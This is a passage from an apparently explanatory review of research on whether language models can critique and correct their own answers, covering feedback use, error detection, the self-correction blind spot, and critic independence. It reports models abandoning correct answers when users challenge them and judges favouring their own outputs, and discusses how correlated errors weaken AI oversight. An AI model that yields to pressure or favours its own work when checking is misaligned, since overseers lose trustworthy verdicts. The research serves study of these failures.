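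To find out whether the critiques' content mattered, they trained three versions of the model on about 10,000 problems. The questions, drafts and corrected answers were identical, and only the critiques differed. The scores below are averages over three training runs, except in the first row. AMC23 is another set of American competition problems.

| Critiques in the training data | MATH-500 | AMC23 | AIME 2024 | GSM8K |
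|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model before this training | 50.6 | 22.5 | 3.3 | 85.3 |
| Specific and relevant | 55.5 | 31.7 | 12.2 | 85.5 |
| Generic | 54.0 | 26.7 | 7.8 | 85.7 |
| Specific but irrelevant | 53.3 | 18.3 | 6.7 | 85.6 |

On the three harder sets, the model trained with relevant critiques scored highest and the one trained with irrelevant critiques scored lowest. On AMC23, the model trained with irrelevant critiques did worse than before training. Scores did not differ on GSM8K, which Kapusuzoglu and colleagues attribute to the model already being close to its ceiling on those easier problems.

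The content of the critiques therefore affected learning, but it accounts for less than half of the gain on MATH-500, the largest of the harder sets. Training with a generic critique produced 3.4 of the 4.9 points there, presumably because the model was still learning from the larger model's corrected answers. The differences in percentage points are larger on the competition sets, but those sets are small. Relevant critiques beat generic ones by two problems out of 40 on AMC23 and by little more than one out of 30 on AIME. The experiment did not directly test a loop in which a model criticizes and revises its answers at the time of use.

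### Supplying better feedback

If a model's own critiques are the weak point, a better-informed critic should help. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) tests this by having a large and a small model revise responses with and without outside feedback. The test used 2,000 examples with four kinds of artificial corruption and 1,000 more natural examples. The table shows how often the revision resolved the issue.

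| Reviser and examples | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Large model, artificial | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Small model, artificial | 42.7% | 77.9% |
| Large model, natural | 70% | 89% |
| Small model, natural | 26% | 53% |

Outside feedback helped in every case. The small model gained more points from it, but the large model had less left to gain. On the natural examples, feedback closed 63% of the large model's remaining gap and 36% of the small model's, so the large model may have made better use of the feedback. The large model also resolved most issues without any feedback. Someone who measured only how often revisions with feedback succeed would credit the feedback with all of those repairs.

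Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Friction*, went further and gave the critic the right answer. Five models from Meta and Anthropic attempted nine sets of problems. When an answer was wrong, GPT-4.1 mini compared it with the correct answer, and with a full solution if there was one, and wrote feedback. The model then tried again, up to ten times. Because the models revised only wrong answers, accuracy could not fall. The researchers wanted to know how far it would rise with a nearly faultless critic.

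Detailed feedback helped much more than a bare statement that the answer was wrong. With detailed feedback, Meta's Llama-4-Maverick reached 73.3% on AIME 2024, 26.7 points higher than with the bare statement, and 96.5% on GPQA, 10.6 points higher. These gains somewhat overstate the value of the critiques. A filter hid the final answer, but intermediate steps from the solution could get through, so the model may sometimes have followed a worked solution that it could not have found just from being told what its error was.

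GPQA questions have four options, so a model that never repeated a rejected answer would reach the right one by its fourth attempt. Given only the bare verdict, Maverick still had about 14% of the questions wrong after ten rounds, which means it was repeating rejected answers and the loop failed to produce even variation. Jiang and colleagues saw the same behaviour on other multiple-choice sets, where models kept returning to one or two options after being told those were wrong.

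Even with the best feedback, every model levelled off below the accuracy it would have reached by using all the feedback correctly. The strongest models remained 15% to 25% below that level on AIME and 3% to 8% below it on GPQA. To find out why, the researchers had OpenAI's o4-mini classify the problems that Claude 3.7 Sonnet never solved, with and without extended thinking. Human annotators agreed with 96% of the classifications in a sample. Failure to use sound feedback accounted for all the unsolved problems on AIME, about 72% on trivia, and 63% to 65% on MMLU-Pro, a set of questions from many academic subjects. Faulty feedback accounted for most of the rest, and for more than a quarter of all failures on MMLU-Pro, even though the critic had been given the correct answers.

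The paper calls the larger category of failures "feedback resistance", but some of them may come from inability, since a model can accept that a step is wrong and still be unable to correct it. In one task, models had to multiply five-digit numbers by the rules of base 16, and none got above 20% after ten rounds.

Another part of the shortfall comes from models repeating answers that have already been rejected. Making their output more random barely helped. Drawing 25 answers and discarding those already rejected clearly improved scores, but they still fell short of the target. The researchers found no link between a model's resistance to correction and its confidence, its familiarity with the subject or the number of reasoning steps in a problem. Different models got stuck on different questions. The models tested date from 2024 and early 2025, and the paper does not establish why they resist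 correction.

### The same critique in different hands

A critique that helps one model revise may do little for another. Kim and colleagues gave the same drafts and critiques to a smaller and a larger reviser. The larger one improved quality by 0.31 to 0.56 points more on a ten-point scale and followed the critiques much more closely. Replacing a small critic with a large one, while keeping the reviser the same, added only 0.02 to 0.15 points.

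The first of these comparisons lacks a control in which the models revise the draft without a critique. A larger model would probably improve a smaller model's draft anyway, so some of its extra gain doesn't come from the feedback. The ratings of how closely each reviser followed the critique are better evidence that the larger model used it more fully, though another language model made those ratings.

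One example they chose to illustrate the problem is a story about martial arts and calligraphy. An 8-billion-parameter critic suggested local changes, such as adding a rival and giving the mentor a stronger role, and the reviser made most of them. A 32-billion-parameter critic proposed reworking the symbolism, the characters' motives, the climax and the ending all at once. A judge that rated each critique without seeing the revision scored the larger critic's higher, but the reviser, which was no larger than the first critic, made only a few isolated changes from it.

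Critics can adapt to a particular reviser. Kim and colleagues trained three critics, each for a different reviser, and used each to help train Qwen3-8B. The critic made for Qwen3-8B raised that model's score by 3.63 points, while the critics made for two smaller models raised it by 2.75 and 2.29.

A weak reviser can also make a draft worse even when the critique is good. Yang, Harris and colleagues had the largest Qwen3 model write the drafts and critiques, and varied the size of the reviser. In 12 of 30 combinations of task and reviser size, the final output scored worse than the draft. The researchers examined 50 cases in which the smallest reviser had made the draft worse. In 41, the critique was not misleading, but the reviser changed parts of the draft that were already correct. In the other nine, the smallest reviser followed bad advice that the largest reviser ignored when given the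 same critique.

Replacing one part of a self-critique loop at a time can show why it fails to improve its answers. If accuracy rises when a sound checker's verdicts replace the model's own, the critic was the problem, as with GPT-4 on graph colouring. If the critique is sound and a stronger reviser succeeds with it, the fault lay in the revision, provided that the stronger reviser does less well without the critique. If a loop does improve its answers, but a shuffled critique or fresh attempts using the same compute improve them just as much, the gain comes only from trying again.

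## How well models find errors that are known to be there

When a loop fails because of its critic, the critic can be tested alone. Researchers give it answers whose errors they already know and check what it reports. GPT-3.5's critique of its own draft about Christina's gift bags shows why one score isn't enough:

- **Detection** is whether the critic calls a wrong answer wrong. GPT-3.5 did.
- **Location** is whether it points to the first wrong step. The draft goes wrong where it multiplies the 12 remaining guests by 0.75. GPT-3.5 pointed to an earlier statement, that Christina needs 0.75 bags per invited guest.
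- **Validity** is whether the stated fault is real. This one wasn't, because the 0.75 comes from the problem itself.
- **False alarms** are objections to right answers, or invented faults in sound work. One wrong draft can't reveal how often a critic makes them.

In terms of the acceptance rates used earlier, the detection rate is one minus the false acceptance rate, and the false-alarm rate is one minus the true acceptance rate. A detection rate means nothing without the other figure. Suppose three critics read the same 100 answers, 20 of them wrong:

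| Critic | Wrong answers caught | Right answers rejected | Objections that are justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects to everything | 20 of 20 | 80 of 80 | 20% |
| Objects to half, at random | 10 of 20 | 40 of 80 | 20% |
| Reads carefully | 14 of 20 | 4 of 80 | 78% |

A test that used only the 20 wrong answers would rank the first critic best, although its verdicts carry no information at all.

The last column also depends on how many of the answers are wrong. The careful critic's objections would be justified 99% of the time if 85 of the 100 answers were wrong, but only 42% of the time if 5 were. Benchmarks that test error-finding tend to include many wrong answers, so a larger share of a critic's objections will usually be false in ordinary use than on the benchmark.

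### Finding the first wrong step

The best-known test of whether models can locate errors is in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues, 2023). It used 2,186 step-by-step solutions written by Google's PaLM 2. The tasks were sorting words, tracking shuffled objects, logical deduction, multistep arithmetic and closing brackets in the right order. For the first four, at least three people looked for the first mistake in each solution, and they almost always agreed. A program marked most of the bracket solutions.

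In one example, PaLM 2 sorts four words alphabetically. It drops "hypochlorite" from the list in its fourth step, then restores the word and gives the right final order. The reasoning contains an error even though the answer is correct, so a benchmark has to specify whether it is scoring a critic's judgment of the reasoning or of the answer.

Five models had to name the first wrong step in a chain of reasoning or report that there was none. GPT-4 scored highest, at 52.9%, followed by GPT-4-Turbo at 48.3%, PaLM 2 at 24.7%, Gemini Pro at 16.1% and GPT-3.5 at 14.8%. Only PaLM 2 was judging its own work, so the other four scores measure how well a model finds errors in another model's reasoning.

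The models were not much better at deciding whether the final answer was wrong. About 85% of the answers were wrong, so a critic that called every answer wrong would have scored 78 on the measure used, a weighted F1 score that combines missed errors and false alarms. The models scored below 78 in 40 of the 60 combinations of model, task and prompt. In one test on shuffled objects, GPT-3.5 scored 78.11, exactly what a critic would get by calling every answer wrong.

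Checking more thoroughly didn't solve the problem. Models correctly recognized far fewer of the flawless solutions when they judged each step separately, especially when they also reasoned about each step. Tyen and colleagues suggest that each additional check is another chance for a false alarm. For example, a critic that wrongly rejects 5% of sound steps will reject 46% of flawless twelve-step solutions.

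To test correction separately, the researchers gave PaLM 2 the true location of its mistake. The model went back to that step, wrote a different one and continued from there. As a control, it did the same from a randomly chosen step. The table shows the share of wrong answers that became right and of right answers that became wrong.

| Task | Corrected, true location | Corrected, random location | Spoiled, true location | Spoiled, random location |
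|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word sorting | 23.5% | 11.8% | 11.1% | 15.6% |
| Shuffled objects | 43.9% | 20.4% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Logical deduction | 36.9% | 21.6% | 11.4% | 13.3% |
| Multistep arithmetic | 18.0% | 10.6% | 0% | 8.9% |
| Brackets | 18.1% | 5.2% | 6.8% | 15.9% |

When given the error's location, the model corrected 1.7 to 3.5 times as many errors, which is good evidence for directed revision. Most wrong answers still stayed wrong, so the paper's title overstates how well models correct errors. Giving the location could also reduce accuracy on easy tasks. Tyen and colleagues calculate that the rates at which the model fixed wrong answers and spoiled right ones on shuffled objects would raise accuracy from 50% to 68.6% but lower it from 99% to 92.8%.

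These models are now old, but it is still useful to test whether newer ones can find the mistake, the step the paper identified as the bottleneck.

### Detecting an error without correcting it, and the reverse

Models correct errors better when they are told where the error is, but a model in a self-critique loop has only its own guess at the location. Li gave three models their own wrong answers to school arithmetic problems and asked them, in separate prompts, to judge the solution, to correct it, and to correct it after reading their own guess at the faulty step.

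| Model | Wrong answers tested | Detected | Corrected | Corrected with its own guess at the location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 168 | 81.5% | 26.8% | 15.5% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 148 | 10.1% | 29.1% | 12.8% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 30 | 56.7% | 16.7% | 26.7% |

Detecting errors didn't predict correcting them. Claude corrected almost three times as many errors as it detected, and Li thinks it may have done so by solving the problems again without recognizing a mistake, which this report calls variation.

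The guessed locations roughly halved the number of corrections for GPT-3.5 and Claude. Together with the results for true locations, this suggests that telling a model where the error is helps if the location is right but does harm if it is wrong. According to the abstract, the hints hurt all three models, but DeepSeek's corrections rose from 5 to 8.

The study is small, and all three models are old. With only 30 errors, DeepSeek's true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 37% to 75%. The detection test used only wrong answers, so it cannot show whether GPT-3.5's 81.5% reflects skill or a habit of answering "incorrect".

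### The same error in the user's text and in the model's own

A model may miss an error because it doesn't know better, or because it doesn't use what it knows. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separates these by showing a model the same error in two places. Asked for 1 + 1, the model either sees "The answer is 3" in the user's message, or finds it at the start of its own reply, where the researcher has inserted it, and continues from there. If it corrects the first and not the second, it had the necessary knowledge. The *self-correction blind spot* is the share of its accuracy that it loses:

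$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{\text{accuracy with the error in its own reply}}{\text{accuracy with the error in the user's message}}$$

Claude Sonnet 4, for instance, answered very simple questions correctly 99.7% of the time when the error was the user's and 42.7% of the time when the error was its own, a blind spot of 57%.

The main experiment tested fourteen open models that had not been trained to reason at length before answering. Their blind spot averaged 64.5%. The questions came in three sets: 286 trivial ones, 1,313 school arithmetic problems with an error inserted into the solution, and 448 harder mathematics problems with errors that a language model had made. The last column shows the results when Tsui added the word "Wait" after the error in the model's reply.

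| Questions | Error in user's message | Error in own reply | Own reply, then "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 91.0% | 49.9% | 95.7% |
| School arithmetic | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79.6% |
| Harder mathematics | 62.0% | 20.0% | 50.4% |

Adding the word "Wait" reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. "But" and "However" also reduced it, though by less. The models could evidently correct many of these errors and needed only a cue to start.

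Tsui traces the problem to training data. In each of the five ordinary instruction datasets he examined, at least three-quarters of the examples contained none of the words that usually begin a correction. Typical examples in two large collections written by reasoning models contained between 30 and 170 of these words. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot, which fits this explanation. Training Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples from one of those collections cut its blind spot by 76%.

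Tsui also measured how a model's internal activity differed when an error was the user's rather than its own, then shifted the activity towards the pattern for a user's error while the model was reading its own. A moderate shift raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on the arithmetic set from 1.9% to 25.8%, while a random shift of the same size had no effect. "Wait" hardly moved the activity in this direction, so it seems to work in some other way.

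The blind spot is mainly a failure to stop and correct an error in the middle of an answer, so the results are less relevant to a generate-and-revise loop than the name suggests. The model isn't asked for criticism whether the error is in the user's message or at the end of its own reply. It has to respond to a user's message, but an error at the end of its own reply may look like a finished answer. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate the effect of who wrote the error from the effect of where it appears in the conversation. A critic in a loop receives the finished draft in a new prompt with an instruction to examine it, which is closer to having the error in the user's message.

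Every question in the benchmark contains an error, so the scores can't show whether "Wait" also makes models abandon right answers. A word that made models doubt everything would also produce very high scores.

### Inserted errors and natural ones

The errors a researcher inserts may be very different from the errors a model makes. No current model would answer 3 to 1 + 1, so a model can easily spot that mistake when it checks the answer. When a model makes its own error, the misunderstanding that caused it may still be there when the model rereads the answer. A critic could therefore find nearly all inserted errors and still miss many of the errors the generator makes.

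Tsui replies that inserted errors are necessary for his purpose, because when a model fails to correct an error it made on its own, nobody can tell whether it lacked the knowledge or failed to use it. He grants that the 64.5% figure describes the controlled test and doesn't estimate how often models miss errors in ordinary use.

Tsui also tested natural errors, using three small models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. He took mistakes that the models had made and left uncorrected, and put them in the user's message. The models then reached the right answer in 4.3% to 10.8% of cases. Tsui reads this as a lower bound on the errors that a model had the knowledge to catch. Some of these successes may only be second attempts that went better, since he scored only the final answer and didn't compare the results with fresh attempts.

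Presenting inserted errors as the user's brought accuracy to between 62% and 91% on the three main sets, but when the small models' own errors were presented the same way, at least 89% remained uncorrected. These results come from different models and questions, so the size of the gap is uncertain. They still suggest that small models fail to correct their natural errors partly because they lack the necessary knowledge, not just because they don't use what they know.

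### A proposed mathematical explanation

In July 2026, Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, offered a theory of the effect. They treat an error as a small disturbance in the model's internal state and multiply together the effects of each step of writing on that state. A number $\rho$, the spectral radius of the product, shows whether repeated application makes the disturbance fade ($\rho < 1$) or lets it persist or grow. They claim that the blind spot occurs exactly when $\rho \geq 1$, and that a word such as "Wait" triggers correction when its relative effect on the state, $\kappa$, is large enough:

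$$\kappa > \frac{1-\rho}{1+\rho}$$

The two claims conflict. Wherever the theory predicts a blind spot, the threshold is zero or negative, so any word with any effect should remove the blind spot. Petrova and Vejsiu concede that the threshold is vacuous there. To explain the effect of "Wait", they use $\rho = 0.95$, a value at which their theory predicts no blind spot. In their proof, they also derive the condition that $\kappa$ must stay *below* the threshold, but then conclude that it must exceed it.

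Another problem is that the proof treats the user's error as fixed text and the model's own error as a disturbance in its state. In Self-Correction Bench, the researcher inserts both errors as fixed text, so the theory does not explain the difference.

The supporting experiments are hard to reconcile with one another. The four text models have measured blind spots of 64.2%, 61.5%, 9.8% and 7.4%, an average of about 36%, yet the main results give 64.5% for the same four without intervention, which is also Tsui's average for his fourteen models. The blind spot has been measured, but there is still no sound theory of it.

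### Challenges that make models abandon right answers

Models can also find fault too readily. In *Are You Sure?*, Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023) ran the FlipFlop experiment, which asked ten models to classify texts or answer multiple-choice questions, then challenged every answer, right or wrong. Across 67,640 conversations, the models changed 46% of their answers on average, and accuracy fell by an average of 17 points.

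The challenge gave the models no information about the answer, but its wording strongly affected how far accuracy fell. "Are you absolutely certain about that?" lowered accuracy by 7 points, while "I don't think so, are you sure?" lowered it by 23. Mentioning a teacher who had called the answer wrong lowered it as much as the second wording.

All ten models changed wrong answers more often than right ones, so a change was some evidence that the original answer was wrong. GPT-4 changed 30.3% of its wrong answers and 10.4% of its right ones. But its initial accuracy was 88.4%, and at that level a model must correct wrong answers at more than seven times the rate at which it spoils right ones to break even. GPT-4's ratio was at most three, and its accuracy fell by 6.4 points.

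The experiment has the opposite flaw to a test that uses only wrong answers. Laban and colleagues point out that a model that never changed its answers would lose no accuracy, which is the best possible result on most tasks. They trained a small model, Mistral-7b, on conversations in which half the challenges were justified, and this reduced its average accuracy loss from 9.5 points to 3.8. The models date from 2023, but the September 2026 study of 29 open models found a milder form of the same problem when it used a neutral prompt to ask for a double-check of yes-or-no answers.

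### More complaints in a review

False alarms are harder to count when the critic writes a list of faults instead of a verdict. *More Criticism Does Not Make a Better Review* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in AI reviews of scientific papers. It distinguishes omission, where a review misses a serious weakness, from overcritique, where a review makes a serious allegation that the evidence doesn't support. The two errors need opposite remedies, so a single quality score wouldn't show which remedy a review needs.

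The EquiReview-R system starts with the complaints that E3, an existing AI reviewer, has made about a paper. For each complaint, it collects the strongest evidence in the paper for and against, and states what would settle the matter. It then keeps, narrows, merges or drops the complaint. After this, it searches for problems that E3 missed, once without seeing E3's complaints and once with them.

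This takes about three times as many model calls as E3 alone, so the researchers added a baseline that matched that number by repeating E3's search for faults. The results cover 271 papers that the researchers had not used to develop the system.

| System | Calls per paper | Complaints per review | Papers with a serious omission | Papers with serious overcritique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E3 | 8.0 | 17.6 | 14.4% | 15.5% |
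| E3, cost-matched | 23.7 | 21.9 | 13.7% | 17.3% |
| EquiReview-R | 23.5 | 12.9 | 12.5% | 8.1% |

Tripling the search added four complaints per review and barely reduced omissions. Overcritique also rose by about five papers, which is weak evidence on its own. The difference between the two systems with equal budgets is much clearer, at about 47 papers compared with 22. Without the step that rechecks existing complaints, EquiReview-R's overcritique rate went back up to 14.2%.

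A second test used pairs of nearly identical papers, one with a planted fault and one without. EquiReview-R found 95.8% of the planted faults and the cost-matched E3 found 96.7%, so measuring detection alone would have put E3 slightly ahead. But on the clean papers, E3 raised false complaints 10.8% of the time, compared with 3.3% for EquiReview-R.

Language models also did the judging in the main comparison. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 assessed each complaint, and a third decided the 30% of items on which they disagreed. They disagreed most about whether a complaint was serious. Zhang and colleagues warn that models from one family may make the same mistakes, and they call for checks by other models and by experts before anyone relies on the system. The comparison is well designed, but its exact percentages depend on the models' judgements.

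### Scoring a critique by its wording or by its result

Benchmarks also differ in how they judge critiques. Some have people or a model rate the critique's text, which can reward an impressive critique that doesn't help, such as the larger critic's advice on the martial arts story.

Another way to grade a critique is to give it to a reviser and score the new answer. This measures usefulness directly, but it can credit a critic that found no real error. GPT-3.5's critique of the gift-bag draft would get full marks because the revision reached the right answer, even though the critique described a fault that wasn't there. This method can also give a correct critique no credit if the reviser is too weak to use it.

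Three benchmarks evaluate critiques differently. RealCritic scores a critique by the correction it leads to. CriticBench treats judging answers and correcting them as separate tasks. ReaLMistake tests whether a critic can tell if a response contains an error, using responses that language models wrote and experts marked for errors. Its design is the most relevant to the narrow question of whether a critic can detect real errors, because the errors are natural and the score doesn't depend on a reviser.

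A benchmark that scores corrections is more informative about the whole loop of critique and revision, if it also measures how well the reviser does without a useful critique. In the experiments by Tyen and colleagues, for example, going back to a randomly chosen step corrected between 5% and 22% of wrong answers.

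## Does a fresh session or a different model make the critic more independent?

A critic may miss an error because it makes the same mistake as the generator. Designers try to prevent this, usually by running the critique in a new session or with a different model.

### What can differ between generator and critic

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, sets out several ways to make a critic independent:

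- **The conversation.** The critic can see the exchange that produced the draft, or only the draft.
- **The request.** The critic can see what the user asked for, or judge the draft without it.
- **Earlier reviews.** The critic can come to the draft new, or have reviewed it before.
- **The model.** The critic can be the generator itself or a different model.

Song also considers whether the critic works as the generator's subordinate, which might make it defer.

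Hiding information from a critic can make it more independent but less useful. For Christina's gift bags, a fresh session would make little difference, because the critic would still read the faulty steps in the draft. Hiding the request would remove the sentence that proves the draft wrong.

Switching models also introduces a difference in ability. A strong model may catch errors that a weak one misses in its own work simply because it catches more errors of every kind. A fair test would have two models each judge both models' answers. If one model is merely better, it would be the better critic of both sets. If independence matters, each model should do better, relative to the other critic, on the answers it didn't write. A simpler control is to compare one review from each model with two reviews from the better model.

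### The same model in a fresh session

Song's experiment used 30 Korean documents: ten pieces of code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. According to the run logs, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote them and then planted five errors in each. Song compared ten kinds of review and ran each kind three times per document, for a total of 900 sessions. A program matched the critics' findings to the 150 planted errors. The table gives F1 scores, which account for both missed errors and false alarms.

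| Critic | Request hidden | Request visible |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, same session | – | 27.1 |
| Claude, same session, second review | – | 21.7 |
| Claude, new session | 28.6 | 23.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27.0 | 24.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.0 | 26.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 32.1 | 32.3 |

A new session with the request hidden scored 1.5 points higher than the same session, not a statistically significant difference. When Claude could see the request in the new session, it scored lower than in the same session, but it was also working in a different role, as a sub-agent.

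The fresh session didn't seem to change which errors Claude found, either. About 60% of the planted errors found by either a same-session or a new-session review were found by both. The overlap was similar between two reviews of the same kind, at 52% for new-session reviews and 62% for same-session reviews.

A second review in the same session scored significantly lower than a review in a new session. But for the second review, Claude had instructions to concentrate on parts it hadn't mentioned before, so it probably spent less effort on errors it had already reported. The low score is therefore weak evidence that an earlier review worsens the critic's judgement.

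Hiding the request from the critic raised the scores of both Gemini models by two to three points and made no difference to GPT-5.4's. Song didn't test whether the gains were significant. The paper suggests that a critic without the requirements has to examine the draft on its merits. The planted errors included false facts and internal contradictions, which a critic can often spot without the request. Hiding the request could do more harm where the generator has misread the question.

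Song's study is a single-author preprint, and Song discloses serious gaps in its records. The 360 sessions in which Claude reviewed its own work have no raw output, only files that another Claude session wrote. For one of the three same-session runs, 92% of the findings appear word for word in the script that created the files. Song couldn't confirm that these findings were real model output and excluded the run. Including it would have increased the new session's lead from 1.5 to 4.1 points. The other same-model records are also unverified.

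### One review from each of two models

The study's main positive result is that one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4, both without the request, together found more errors than two new-session reviews by Claude. The mixed pair found 85 of the 150 planted errors (56.7%), compared with 64 (42.7%) for the Claude pair, a statistically significant difference.

However, GPT-5.4's single review also found 64 errors, as many as the two Claude reviews combined, so the better comparison is with two GPT-5.4 reviews. On the 29 documents where every review succeeded, the two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82. A gap of six errors could easily be chance, so the mixed pair's benefit may come mostly from adding a better critic.

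The result also depends on which runs are paired. Claude's three new-session runs found 56, 37 and 29 errors, and the headline comparison uses the first. Across all combinations, the mixed pairs found between 44.7% and 56.7% of the errors, and the Claude pairs found between 30.0% and 42.7%. The scoring may also have put Claude at a disadvantage, because the matching program looked for Korean keywords and 20 of Claude's 30 reviews in the first run were in English.

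Some results suggest that the models have different strengths. Claude in a new session scored higher on code (40.7, compared with at most 37.2 for GPT-5.4), while GPT-5.4 scored higher on tutorials (up to 42.1, compared with 24.5 for Claude). Reviews by different models also overlapped less (37% to 46%) than repeated reviews by one model (52% to 62%). However, Song didn't run significance tests on these differences, and unequal detection rates alone can lower the overlap.

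A critic from another developer can introduce false alarms of its own. Gaps in the critic's knowledge accounted for 9.4% of the other models' false alarms, according to a keyword count that nobody checked by hand. In most of these cases, the critic flagged a feature or tool as non-existent when the generator had used it correctly.

Song repeated the comparison on existing results from ReaLMistake, the benchmark of natural errors that experts marked. Two reviews from different models found only 0.5 percentage points more of the wrong responses than two from the same model, a difference indistinguishable from zero. The critics were from early 2024, and the two same-model reviews differed only in their prompts, so this neither confirms nor refutes the main result.

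### Checking within and across model families

Lu and colleagues ran a much larger comparison of 37 openly available models on nine benchmarks. The models judged their own answers, those of different-sized models in the same family, and those of models from other families. Verifier gain was smallest when models checked their own answers, somewhat larger within a family, and largest across families.

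Models that were better at solving problems did not gain more from checking their own answers. Compared with less accurate models, they accepted a larger share of the wrong answers that came from themselves or their own model family, and a slightly smaller share of those from other families.

To see whether similarity was responsible, the researchers used a separate program to convert each solution from twelve models into a list of numbers representing its content, then measured how close two models' solutions were. Critics accepted more wrong answers when they were more similar to the generator, both within and across families. Across families, gains were also smaller when the two models were more similar.

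Training models to reason strengthened the pattern. Lu and colleagues compared Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models before and after such training. It made them much better at solving problems, especially Qwen3, but they then accepted more of their own wrong answers and gained less from checking themselves. Their gains from checking other families rose. (The researchers counted a base model and its trained version as separate families, so a critic from "another family" could be a close relative.)

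They attribute this to reasoning models already checking their work while solving a problem, which leaves less for a second check to find. They searched the models' solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and "wait". These appeared in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1% to 2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. The count measures how often models use the language of checking, but not how often they catch an error that way.

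This would also explain an apparent conflict with *Mind the Gap*, which found that relative gains from self-checking rose with training compute. That study used older models, and older model families also gained more from self-checking in the experiments by Lu and colleagues.

Differences in ability could also explain part of the result. An accurate model makes few errors, and those may be hard for it to detect. When it checks other families, it often judges weaker models, which make more errors, and probably more obvious ones. Verifier gain would then be larger across families even if independence made no difference. The similarity analysis is better evidence for independence, but it doesn't adjust for the models' accuracy.

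The models had at most 72 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for the strongest models of 2026. But they are a good reason not to assume that a stronger model will be better at critiquing itself.

### Different models, the same wrong answers

A second model is most useful as a critic if its mistakes differ from the generator's. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often models make the same mistakes, using public records of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. In data from Stanford's HELM leaderboard, covering 71 models and 14,042 questions, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time. With three wrong options, random errors would match 33% of the time. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, the rate was 42%, against 13% by chance.

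Suppose a critic answers each question itself, accepts the generator's answer if the two match, and gets half of the generator's missed questions wrong. If the two give the same wrong answer 60% of the time when both are wrong, the critic accepts 30% of the generator's wrong answers. If the critic's wrong answers were random, it would accept only 17%.

Models from the same company or with the same basic architecture agreed more often on wrong answers. But models from different companies can also make the same errors. On HELM, a Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same option on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

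More accurate models also shared more errors, even when the researchers accounted for company and, where known, architecture. Some of this overlap may come from the questions. A wrong option can tempt any reader, and if the answer key is wrong, every model that answers correctly will appear to make the same mistake. Faulty keys would account for a larger share of an accurate model's apparent errors.

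Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that adjusts for accuracy. Accurate models agree often simply because both are right, so the measure asks how far their agreement exceeds that of independent models:

$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is how often the two models would choose the same option, given the probabilities they assign to each, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is how often two independent models with the same accuracy would be expected to agree. For example, two models that each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly would agree about 65% of the time if they were independent. If they agree 80% of the time, $\kappa_p$ is about 0.42. A value of zero means they agree no more than independent models would.

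The researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same group. The more accurate models had higher $\kappa_p$, and question difficulty explained little of the increase. This suggests that independent critics become harder to find as models improve, though the data predate the models of 2026.

As with Knight and Leveson's programs, a second opinion is still useful because the models don't always fail together.

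### Bias or merit?

A model might also accept its own errors because it prefers its own writing. An early test of this, *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024), had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a small Llama 2 model summarize news articles. Each model then compared its own summary with one by another model or a person and judged which was better. In a separate test, it judged which of the two it had written.

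The models tended to choose their own summaries. GPT-4 could also tell its own summaries from those of other models and people with 73.5% accuracy. Training GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognize their own summaries better proportionally increased their preference for them.

The researchers also labelled each summary with its author, sometimes swapping the labels. On one of two sets of articles, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 then preferred whichever summary had their own name on it. This is good evidence that a label naming the author can affect the verdict. The labels had no clear effect on the other set of articles or for Llama 2.

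GPT-4 may have preferred its own summaries because they were better, and this part of the study had no human ratings to check that against. The researchers respond that in each pair of models, the rates at which the two models preferred their own summaries added up to more than 100%. If GPT-4 prefers its own summary to GPT-3.5's 70% of the time, and GPT-3.5 prefers its own 60% of the time, they must disagree about some of the same summaries. That shows at least one model is biased, but not which one or how much of either preference is justified.

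The judgements were also unstable. When the researchers swapped the order of the two summaries, GPT-4 changed its preference 25% of the time, GPT-3.5 58% and Llama 2 89%. The researchers averaged over both orders to correct for this.

Later work used questions with known answers, which makes it easier to separate a judge's bias from the quality of the answers. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark free-text answers from 39 models without an answer key. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked a smaller Qwen model right 71% of the time and a Llama model right 67% of the time. On a multiple-choice version of the same questions, the smaller Qwen model had scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

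All nine judges gave higher marks to models whose answers were more like their own. The correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65 after the researchers adjusted for the marked models' accuracy. It was no higher than 0.45 for the three judges with at least 70 billion parameters, so larger judges seem less affected. The design is correlational, so it can't establish that similarity causes the higher marks.

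The results from Lu and colleagues support the same conclusion. Strong models accepted more wrong answers from their own family than from others. Since a wrong answer never deserves to be accepted, merit can't fully explain why models prefer their own answers, although the difficulty of the errors may still play a part.

The effects in both of these later studies can occur without a model recognizing its own writing. A critic that makes the same mistake as the author will accept the wrong answer no matter who wrote it. Hiding the author's identity could therefore reduce favouritism, but it would not fix a shared mistake.

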